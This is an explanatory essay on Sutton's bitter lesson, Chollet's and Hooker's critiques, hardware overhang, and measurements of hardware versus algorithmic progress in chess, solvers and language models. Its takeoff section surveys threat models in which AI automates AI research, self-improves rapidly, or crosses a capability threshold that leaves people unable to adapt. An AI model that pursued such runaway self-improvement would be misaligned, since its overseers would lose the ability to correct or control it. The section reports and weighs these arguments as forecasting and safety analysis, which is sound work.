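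Nielsen's main complaint is that Sutton's word "ultimately" gives no time scale. Knowing that general methods will win in the end doesn't help someone choose a method for the next five or ten years. In 1997, for example, chess knowledge was still worth adding. Deep Blue's designers thought that its rule about rooks behind pawns that could capture was critical in one game against Kasparov that year. Nielsen guessed that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. He had no evidence, but the guess is plausible given how much computation AlphaZero's training took.

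Built-in knowledge is still valuable in parts of physics. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some calculations about subatomic particles are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but work once researchers build in the symmetries of the problem. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the bitter lesson applies mainly where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Rezende's version seems more useful than Sutton's general rule, because a researcher can check the condition before choosing a method. It also fits Sutton's own examples fairly well, since nobody wrote down good rules for judging a Go position.

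### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

François Chollet, then at Google, questioned what success through more compute would prove. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Comparing two systems therefore requires considering the range of tasks, how far each task differs from what the system and its developers had prepared for, and how much prior knowledge and experience the system needed. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience is more intelligent.

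Developers can therefore give a program skill in two ways, by writing knowledge into it or by supplying more data. Chollet illustrated the second with a lookup table, a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, but it would be no better than at the start at handling anything unlike its stored examples.

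His real-world example was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but it could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet's argument is compatible with Sutton's, since more compute could be the best way to gain skill even if skill is a poor measure of intelligence. But Chollet's argument counts against treating a record score as a step towards general intelligence. His definition is also disputed. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence.

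Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI, to measure what he had in mind. Each task in the original set shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Systems based on deep learning now do well on it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5%. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of unfamiliar interactive environments, the best of the leading models scored only about 0.5% in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September OpenAI's latest model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

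These scores count heavily against Chollet's 2019 judgement that deep learning models were conceptually similar to his lookup table, although he allowed that later methods derived from deep learning might generalise better. They are weaker evidence about efficiency in his sense, because a score leaves out how much data and compute the developer used beforehand, and Chollet had warned that developers can generate unlimited practice material for some tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a separate worry, that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. The rise from 62.7% to 99.9% also fits poorly with the view that compute alone drives progress, since it came from different software around the same model.

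### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then also at Google, thought nobody could judge ideas separately from the machines that ran them. Hooker (2020) used the phrase "the hardware lottery", also the paper's title, for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Hooker's main example was neural networks. By 1989 researchers had used backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, to train convolutional networks. Hooker says it took about three decades for most of the field to take deep networks seriously, and she blames the delay largely on hardware. Ordinary processors worked through instructions one at a time and fetched data from memory through a single narrow channel. Training a network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which requires a lot of data and is much faster when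 a machine does many multiplications at once.

Most of the specialised AI computers of the 1980s did not help neural networks, because their builders designed them for the logic-based languages used in expert systems. The few chips made for neural networks cost too much to keep improving. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games, solved the problem because they perform many simple calculations at the same time. Researchers began to train networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, Hooker reports, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

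Hardware may not explain the whole delay, since large collections of labelled images also appeared in those years. Even so, the example doesn't fit neatly on either side of the debate between compute and ideas. The idea had existed for decades and total computing power had been growing all along, but there had been no cheap machine of the right kind.

Neural networks eventually benefited from suitable hardware, which other methods may still lack. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which are optimised for multiplying matrices. A poor result might therefore mean either that the idea is bad or that the chip is wrong for it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion models, which repeatedly refine a passage,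 could be at a similar disadvantage against Transformers.

Today's networks succeeded partly because they run well on GPUs, which complicates any prediction about new kinds of computer. Testing a very different machine with these networks could understate what it can do, because the methods that would suit it best may not exist yet, or researchers may have abandoned them years ago. But a machine that arrives before those methods will be of little use at first.

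That also makes such machines hard to fund. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip takes $30–80 million and two to three years, and said that a chip only makes economic sense if it is used for more than three years. Companies therefore build chips for methods that already sell, while analog, optical, brain-like and quantum computers struggle to attract investment. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for future machines before those machines are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build them.

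### Testing the bitter lesson

Sutton drew his lesson from four fields in which methods that used more computation had won. Nielsen pointed to problems that Sutton left out. Programmers do not use deep learning to make pocket calculators or operating systems, and better algorithms have contributed far more than faster chips to splitting large whole numbers into their prime factors. Nielsen thought that dismissing these as not AI problems came close to defining AI as whatever people cannot program by hand. Systems such as AlphaEvolve now write code, which makes the operating-system example less clear-cut, but the programs they write are still conventional. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted that compute plus general methods "keeps winning" and asked more generally which problems this is true of.

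Some of the evidence goes beyond the examples Sutton chose. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* describes a study of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, which found strong adherence to the lesson's principles. This is better evidence of what the field came to believe than of what caused its progress. The article also describes experiments in reinforcement learning in which general techniques for stabilising training beat improvements made specifically for reinforcement learning. Those techniques didn't need a bigger computer, so the result supports the lesson's claim about general methods but not its claim about computing power.

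The lesson may also be circular. Sutton describes general methods as ones that keep improving with more computation, even when there is already a great deal of it. If that is the definition, it is no surprise that they win as computation grows. In the Patel interview, though, he mentioned that researchers used to call search and learning "weak" methods because they relied only on general principles, while "strong" methods drew on human knowledge. Anyone could apply those labels before knowing which methods would win, and the names suggest that many people expected the strong ones to. Under this older definition, the lesson is a claim that could have turned out false.

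Language models are the most important case that the definition leaves unclear. Sutton told Patel that whether they fit the lesson was an interesting question. They improve with more computation, at least until they run out of internet text, but they also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and would count that as another instance of the lesson. Yet many people already cite his essay as a reason to scale up language models, as Patel pointed out. If language models stay ahead, these people will say the lesson was right. The lesson therefore doesn't predict whether language models will be overtaken, since either outcome would be taken to confirm it.

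Sutton's more specific objection is that a model trained to imitate text has no goal in the world, and that nothing in its training shows whether an answer was right. Patel replied that models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the goal is clear. He thought imitation could give a model a good enough start for trial and error to work, and in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) he called the two kinds of learning complementary. DeepSeek trained R1 with imitation first, then trial and error. Sutton accepted that a mathematics problem supplies a goal, but said a system has to learn about the physical world from experience. He added that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, because researchers become attached to it.

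GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 support Patel's view so far, as they show a model coping with unfamiliar environments. But such a model lacks the continual learning Sutton wants, because it does not keep adjusting its parameters as it plays. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed started a company, Oak Lab, to work on continual learning. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he is aiming for a system that runs on about 20 watts, the figure for the brain that Brooks had used against him. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also said that he could not yet build his proposed design and that human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to 胡's (2026) report from the World AI Conference, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

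Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, is looking for a better algorithm himself. In IBM's *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat*, he said that more computing power helps but is not the central ingredient of intelligence. He told Patel that the lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and might not hold for the next. He and Brooks both accept that people have to invent methods, but they still disagree about how much knowledge of particular tasks those methods should contain.

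Neither essay measures how much computing power and ideas each contributed to AI's progress. One way to find out is to run newer methods on the hardware of an earlier period and compare them with the methods people used then. The newer methods should do only a little better if computing power drove most of the progress, but most of the improvement should remain if ideas did. If Hooker is right, the result will also depend on the kind of machine.

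## Could new hardware bring a sudden jump? The two views

People who expect new hardware to cause a sudden jump in AI may have different scenarios in mind. A new kind of computer could itself be an unexpected advance, or hardware could improve at its usual pace until something else turns that improvement into a sudden change. An objection to one scenario may not apply to the other.

### Four ways hardware could cause a jump

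The simplest way hardware could cause a jump is through a sudden fall in the price of computing. A new machine would do the calculations that today's models need at a small fraction of the cost. Developers would spend the same money on far larger training runs, and their models would improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in several. This would not require a new AI method. But the machine would have to speed up nearly all of the work, factories would have to make it in large numbers, and the extra compute would have to produce a noticeable gain in ability, even though a model's error falls only slowly as compute grows.

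A new machine could also make a different method practical. Researchers might know of a method that would learn far better than today's networks but runs too slowly on GPUs to be useful. With a machine that suits it, they could try it at full size, and performance would rise without anyone spending more. According to Hooker, GPUs did something like this for neural networks. A jump of this kind requires a good method to exist already, which nobody can confirm until the machine is built.

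In a hardware overhang, the order is reversed, and the machines already exist when someone finds a method that can use them well. The discovery is the sudden event, and the hardware determines how big its effects are.

Models could also cross a threshold without any sudden change in hardware or methods. Compute would grow and models would improve steadily until they could do something that transforms their effect on the world, such as carrying out AI research without people. Even then, the change need not be instantaneous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a path with no single leap, on which early systems speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up many times, and each stage is shorter than the last.

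### The overhang argument

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg developed the overhang argument in response to forecasts like Moravec's. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), they summarised those forecasts as predicting that cheap computers would exceed the power of the human brain within several decades, that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060.

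The second step is weak because it takes the software for granted, as Moravec's estimate did. In a blog post about their work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg reported that in many fields the link between better hardware and better AI was real but fairly weak. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that progress was limited by a shortage of ideas, which come slowly and build on one another, so ten thousand researchers working for one year probably cannot achieve as much as a thousand working for ten.

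The two researchers then asked how much spare hardware would exist when the software arrived. If the software is easy to develop, someone will build human-level AI as soon as a large project can afford the computers. That first system will use nearly all the compute its owners can buy, so they cannot run many copies, and further growth has to wait for more hardware. If the software is hard to develop, computers will keep getting cheaper while people work on it. Suppose computing power per dollar grows g-fold a year and the software arrives t years after the hardware first became affordable. The money that would once have paid for one copy will then pay for about g^t copies. At the recent growth rate of 1.3-fold a year, a ten-year delay gives 14 copies, and a thirty-year delay gives about 2,600.

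So people who are pessimistic about software should expect human-level AI to arrive late but have sudden effects. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late and smooth arrival. He also considered a late arrival more dangerous, because decades of disappointing results would leave most societies unprepared, and whoever succeeded first would have strong reasons to compromise on safety. He wrote that deliberately slowing Moore's law might help, but he doubted anyone would want to.

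Luke Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) that owners could copy the first human-level AI onto so many machines that AIs would soon outnumber people. In their account, the copies might also think thousands or millions of times faster than people.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, placed overhang in a wider model. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, the model is

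rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around human level because a project could buy orders of magnitude more hardware, a system that had learned to read could learn from the whole internet, and finding a single missing insight might make everything else work. He concluded that AI would probably go from human level to far beyond it within minutes to years, though he did not rule out decades.

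A commenter on the guide objected that if extra hardware is cheap and helpful, a project would probably already be using a great deal of it by the time it reached human level. One reader answered that the right method might be so unlike earlier ones that it would not work at all until it suddenly did. But the same reader admitted that the method would then be the cause of the jump, and this still doesn't explain why the method should arrive all at once. The objection has become stronger since 2014, because language models improve with more compute, which gives their developers every reason to buy it.

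### Thresholds and the efficiency of the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think a jump could happen even if there is no spare hardware. They explain why in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the book's companion site. Humans evolved from chimpanzee-like ancestors slowly by human standards but quickly by evolutionary ones, and industrial civilisation then arrived faster still. Both changes were too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that took up a sizeable part of the world's computers might be just clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster and smarter AIs could follow soon afterwards.

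If so, a policy that some people have drawn from the overhang argument would fail. They argued that developers should build AI as quickly as possible, so that the most capable systems always need most of the world's hardware and no reserve builds up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for speed in 2023. If Anyone Builds It argues that even a system that uses all the available hardware could cross a threshold. Building AI sooner also does nothing to make it care about what its designers want. And Altman went on to pursue far more computing hardware, which is hard to reconcile with a worry about having too much of it.

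The site supports its claim that AI could become far more efficient by comparing power use. A modern data centre needs as much electricity as a small city, while a person needs about 100 watts, including physical activity. Advocates of brain-like computers make a similar comparison with the brain alone, which uses about 20 watts. The brain proves that general intelligence can run on very little power. But a data centre serves many users at once, so comparing it with one person exaggerates the gap. Part of the brain's efficiency may also come from its ability to learn from few examples, which a new chip would not provide. And the brain's efficiency gives no reason to think that engineers would close the gap in one step.

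Once AI can do AI research, a jump might not need new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems keep improving the software that runs on existing chips. Progress could be especially fast because nobody would have to build factories.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, however, and that could slow the loop. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this objection using a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on research labour L and compute K, both set to 1 today, the formula is

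pace of software progress = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other. If L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and the pace approaches K × 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, that is 32 times today's pace, close to the limit of about 30 that Forethought gives for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. The limit is very sensitive to ρ, falling to 4 at ρ = −0.5 and rising to about 1,000 at ρ = −0.1. It is also proportional to K, so a new machine that supplied ten times the compute would raise it tenfold. If the objection is right, hardware would matter more after AI took over AI research than it does now.

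The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the feedback loop would get so far. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the growth assumptions behind predictions of runaway self-improvement lack support, and that the leading philosophical defences do not provide that support.

### The case for gradual change

The best-known argument against a sudden jump comes from *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018). He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the economy. He therefore expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about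 3% today, so his "slow takeoff" would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards.

The argument depends on competition. In a later online discussion about whether a small group could find a valuable secret that everyone else had missed, Christiano said that the more people have searched an area, the more work it takes to do much better, and that this holds very strongly in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). By this reasoning, an ordinary AI chip is unlikely to become a thousand times better overnight, because many well-funded companies are looking for the same improvements. Fewer people work on unconventional machines, so a surprise there is easier to imagine. But a small field has few factories and little software, which would delay the effect on AI.

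Yudkowsky accepted that worse versions of a technology usually come first but denied that their effects are proportionate to their quality. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 20% as well as the aeroplane that succeeded. AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, he said, yet it broke the trend in Go. He also thought that regulation would keep weaker AI from showing up in economic statistics. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes far longer.

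In an essay quoted in his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that evolution was not optimizing chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make AI useful and will find the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky answered that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain still produced an animal that could build nuclear plants, so some designs do gain a great deal of general ability from a small change. Christiano's explanation weakens the comparison between evolution and AI, but it does not show that AI has no threshold of this kind. Yudkowsky's examples show that such thresholds exist in nature and engineering, but not where one lies for AI or whether more compute alone would carry a system across it.

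AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviewed the arguments for a jump more widely. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with broadly human-level ability. At the time, the group had verified only about five cases in which a technology jumped ahead by more than ten years of progress at its previous rate. It found no argument strong enough to expect such a jump in AI, though it called the question open.

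AI Impacts responds to the overhang argument by saying that new AI would mostly replace slightly worse AI, rather than spread onto empty machines. When a company releases a better audio player, millions of people can copy it at once, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts argues that making many copies can therefore amplify a jump but cannot start one. It gives the same answer to the argument, which If Anyone Builds It also makes, that the hardware used to train an AI can run many copies of it afterwards. Yudkowsky would reply that near a threshold the slightly worse version may be almost useless, so replacing it everywhere would change a great deal.

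A threshold may also produce a smaller jump in value for money than in technical performance. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who see this coming will spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers then get a far better gun at a far higher price, so speed jumps but value for money does not. A company with the only machine of its kind could also keep much of the benefit by charging nearly as much per calculation as its rivals. The argument about spending holds only if people know roughly where the threshold is, and Yudkowsky worries that they will not.

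AI Impacts also considered whether extra hardware might bring disproportionate gains, as larger brains seem to have done. If it did, developers would already be using enormous amounts of hardware, so the gains would come gradually unless developers suddenly became able to use much more. In 2018 the group knew of no particular reason to expect that. A radically cheaper machine would be such a reason, so this part of the group's argument depends on whether anyone can build one.

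### Overhang or shortage in 2026

The AI boom may itself have drawn on an overhang. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), Steve Newman writes that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to designs better suited to AI. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved onto computers. Newman says the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or nearly fivefold a year on average.

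This was a different kind of overhang from the one Bostrom described. It consisted largely of factories, data and work ready for automation, and companies needed years to turn it into AI systems. This kind of overhang can produce very fast growth without an overnight jump.

Newman thinks the reserve is running down. AI agents, which can work on a task for minutes or hours after a single request, have pushed demand for compute above supply. Providers are tightening usage limits, and rents for four-year-old Nvidia H100 chips, which had been falling, have begun to rise sharply. He thinks the shortage may slow progress but expects it to continue, because companies are building new factories and algorithms keep improving, so each chip can do more. He also suggests that AI may take over as a driver of progress by speeding up its own development.

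Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published the same month, leaves more room for growth. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million H100 chips and that the leading developers do not yet use most of it. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore increase their shares rapidly over the next few years. After that, Epoch thinks continued scaling would require an economic transformation. It calls its estimates of the developers' compute tentative.

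The two accounts are compatible, since compute that leading developers do not control can still be in use. A developer would have to outbid other users for it. Even then, a developer that started with a tenth of the world's AI compute could increase its compute at most tenfold by taking all the rest, which equals about 1.6 years of growth in training compute at the recent rate of 4.1-fold a year.

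The rising rents suggest that little hardware in 2026 is idle for lack of a method that can use it. But AI Impacts' definition of an overhang also covers busy machines, if their owners could divert them to powerful new systems. If someone found a method that did the same work with a thousandth of the compute, the chips now in use could do a thousand times as much of it, and their owners would have a strong reason to switch. The shortage makes a jump from idle hardware less likely, but it would also increase the effect of a sudden fall in the price of computing, because developers already have methods and customers for the extra compute.

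### Where the two views part

Much of the dispute is about how ability increases with compute. If ability rises as smoothly as scaling laws suggest, even a machine a thousand times cheaper would bring a large but limited improvement. But if important abilities appear only above some threshold, a modest increase in compute might be enough to cause a sudden jump.

The two sides also read history differently. Computers have become vastly cheaper since the 1950s, and GPUs gave AI a new kind of hardware. If none of this made AI jump, a new machine would have to differ in some important way to cause a jump. Even one clear case of hardware making AI jump would make the low base rate of jumps in technology generally less reassuring.

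Parallel computers help only with work that programmers can divide among processors, and quantum or optical computers help only with certain kinds of calculation. Even if a new machine could instantly do the calculations that take up half of a training run, the whole run would be only twice as fast.

Even a machine that could do nearly all of the work would cause a sudden jump only if AI developers could adopt it quickly. If adoption took ten years of building factories and rewriting software, developers would see the extra compute coming and get it gradually. If existing factories could make the machine and it could run existing programs, far more compute could arrive within a year or two.

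## How much of past progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms

Researchers can run new software on old hardware, or old software on new hardware, and measure how much of the improvement each combination reproduces. Old programs still run, and researchers can imitate a slow computer by giving a program less time on a fast one. Chess is the easiest field to test this way because its engines have ratings going back to the 1980s.

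Christiano described the test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran it convincingly. The first half measures how little compute a new engine needs to beat an old engine running on the computer it was written for. The second half measures how much compute the old engine needs to keep up with the new engine on its own computer. Christiano expected the answers to differ because programmers tune an engine for the machines of its day. In his made-up example, the new engine wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to keep up. Software that is better adapted to bigger computers is therefore a third cause of progress, alongside better software and bigger computers.

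### Chess engines on faster and slower machines

Hippke took up the request on the forum LessWrong and ran the new-software half of the experiment with Stockfish 8, a version from 2016. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), he played the engine against a copy of itself with half as much time, then repeated the match at lower and lower speeds until he had halved the compute twelve times.

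| Positions examined per move | Elo | Elo lost in the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3,288 | 14 |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 28 |
| 546,000 | 3,097 | 108 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 86 |
| 8,500 | 2,238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

The individual steps are noisy because Hippke played only 100 games per match at the top of the range. Even if 70% of those games are draws, the standard error is about 20 Elo, so the true loss from the first halving of compute could easily be zero or 40. But the overall pattern is clear. Cutting compute sixteenfold lowers the rating by 97 Elo at the top of the range and by 899 at the bottom.

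Stockfish 8 still played at about Kasparov's level when slowed to the speed of a 1997 desktop computer. Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer to reach that level, and desktop programs running on the computers of their own day reached it only around 2006. Hippke therefore put the hardware overhang in chess, the delay between computers being fast enough and programs being good enough, at about ten years. The computer speeds he assigned to each year could be off by a factor of a few. Modern engines also contain knowledge that programmers gained by running huge numbers of test games on modern computers, so better ideas alone would not have been enough to write Stockfish 8 in 1997.

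Running old software on new hardware proved harder. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, so the result couldn't show how large the gap was. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) instead compared a closer pair, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those eight years, the number of positions a good desktop processor could examine each second rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million, but Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13.

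Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo with eight times the compute. That is 50% of the 379-point gap between the two versions on an independent rating list, and 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke concluded that compute explained 30–50% of the progress and algorithms the rest.

This probably overstates compute's share. If the ratings compare the two versions on equal machines, as an engine team's own tests normally do, the gap between them reflects only the software gain. The hardware gain must then be added, so compute's share would be 189 out of 568 points (33%) or 189 out of 820 (23%). Counting in doublings of compute avoids Elo. Software was worth five doublings (32-fold) and hardware three (eightfold), so hardware's share is three-eighths, or 38%. Software contributed more than hardware in every version of the calculation, though all of Hippke's games in this test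 lasted 30 seconds or less.

Tom Adamczewski reached nearly the opposite result in 2022, finding that hardware had contributed about twice as much as software to progress in computer chess. Both results can be right because the answer depends on the period, and hardware improved much faster in the 1990s and 2000s than it did later. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* reports a test by Bob Hyatt, the programmer of Cray Blitz and its successor, Crafty. On the same machine, the 2010 version of Crafty was 360 Elo stronger than the 1995 version. The article estimates that computers became about a thousand times faster, which is ten doublings. At the 70 Elo per doubling that chess programmers often assume, the faster hardware would be worth 700 Elo, about twice as much as the software. For 2010 to 2022, a post in the forum thread *Software vs hardware* repeats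 an estimate that the best processors became ten times faster while Stockfish's software gained the equivalent of 400 times more compute. That estimate is rough and comes from a chat channel, but it agrees in direction with Hippke's test.

The split between hardware and software depends as much on the level of play as on the period. On Stockfish 8's curve, gaining 360 Elo takes about 2.2 times the compute at the bottom of the range and about 150 times at the top. Faster hardware therefore explains most of the progress in reaching an early program's standard, while software explains the progress in reaching a recent one's, since an old engine can hardly play that well with any amount of compute. The gain per doubling of compute also varies between engines. In a similar test, the rival engine Houdini 3 kept gaining more than 70 Elo per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while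 Stockfish 8's gain had fallen below 70 by about 1 million.

### Other kinds of software

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) looked beyond chess to areas including Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation and machine learning. She found that gains from better algorithms were typically 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, which would mean algorithms accounted for between a third and a half of the total.

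*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several later comparisons. The most direct is the "time leap" experiment that Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider published in 2020. They tested SAT solvers, the kind of program behind the proof about Pythagorean triples, by running solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999 and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better computers. This is a cleaner test than most chess comparisons, because the researchers used real old machines instead of slowing down new ones.

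Another team compared programs from about 2001 and 2020 that find the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The algorithms became nine times faster on problems where every quantity could vary smoothly, and 50 times faster on problems where some quantities had to be whole numbers. Hardware became about 20 times faster over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale it contributed 58% of the speed-up on the first type of problem and 43% on the second. These averages leave out problems that the old programs could not solve at all, and the team considered being able to solve those the most important advance.

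Rates of improvement also vary widely around the average. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson examined more than 100 families of algorithms in 2021. For problems with a million items, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, while many others had hardly improved. How much of a field's progress came from algorithms therefore depends partly on whether anyone happened to find a much better one.

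### Neural networks

A neural network's performance depends on the compute used to train it, so researchers usually compare training methods instead of swapping finished programs. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They retrained well-known networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the requirement halved about every 15 months. They also found that a 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 system to translate English into French equally well.

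In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. He kept it the same size but trained it with modern techniques, and it made 60% fewer errors. Some of the improvement since 1989 therefore came from techniques that would have helped even a small network in 1989.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) took a statistical approach to image recognition. They fitted a formula to the results of published models and divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. With two causes, the Shapley value is the average of the two halves of Christiano's swap. Write V(s, h) for performance with software s on hardware h. The credit for software is then

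½ × [V(new, old) − V(old, old)] + ½ × [V(new, new) − V(old, new)]

The first bracket is the benefit of new software on the old hardware, and the second is its benefit on the new hardware. By this method, algorithms explained 25–70% of the gains, compute 30–55% and larger datasets 10–30%. The ranges for algorithms and compute overlap, so either could have mattered more. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every nine months, considerably faster than Hernandez and Brown's figure.

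Ho and colleagues extended this approach to language models. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They then took the scaling law with separate terms for parameters N and training tokens D, and let better methods make both count for more as time passed:

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and the fitted constants a and b are the rates of improvement. So a model published later behaves as if it were larger and trained on more text. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

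Between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic improvement at about this rate would have been equivalent to using 22,000 times more compute. Developers' actual compute use grew about a millionfold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in "effective compute", with actual compute accounting for slightly under two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. A Shapley calculation attributed 60–95% of the performance gains to compute and 5–40% to algorithms.

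Those figures seem to show that computing power drives AI, but most of the added compute came from larger budgets, not better hardware. If FLOP per dollar rose 1.3-fold a year throughout, calculations became only about 11 times cheaper in nine years. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware then supplied about 10% of the growth in effective compute, better methods 42% and larger budgets 48%. Growing budgets play no part in chess comparisons between ordinary desktop computers, which is another reason the shares from the two fields differ.

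Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure because no pair of models in their data showed a gain that large. Developers also adopted better methods and larger computers at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects with a statistical fit. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this correlation could have inflated the estimate about tenfold. The formula also assumes that a better method helps small and large models by the same factor.

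### Taking apart the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions made up the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a working model with an older version. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss after each replacement.

No single component made a large difference. A newer way of telling the network the order of the words cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.44. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range cut it by a factor of 1.87, a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters by 1.67, and a newer activation function (the simple formula each unit applies to its input) by 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training changed the result by less than 5%.

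The improvements also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of a modern Transformer with older versions at the same time, it needed only 1.33 times more compute, although multiplying the effects of replacing each one separately predicted 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because it doesn't fit the other parts. Swapping single parts therefore exaggerates how much each one matters.

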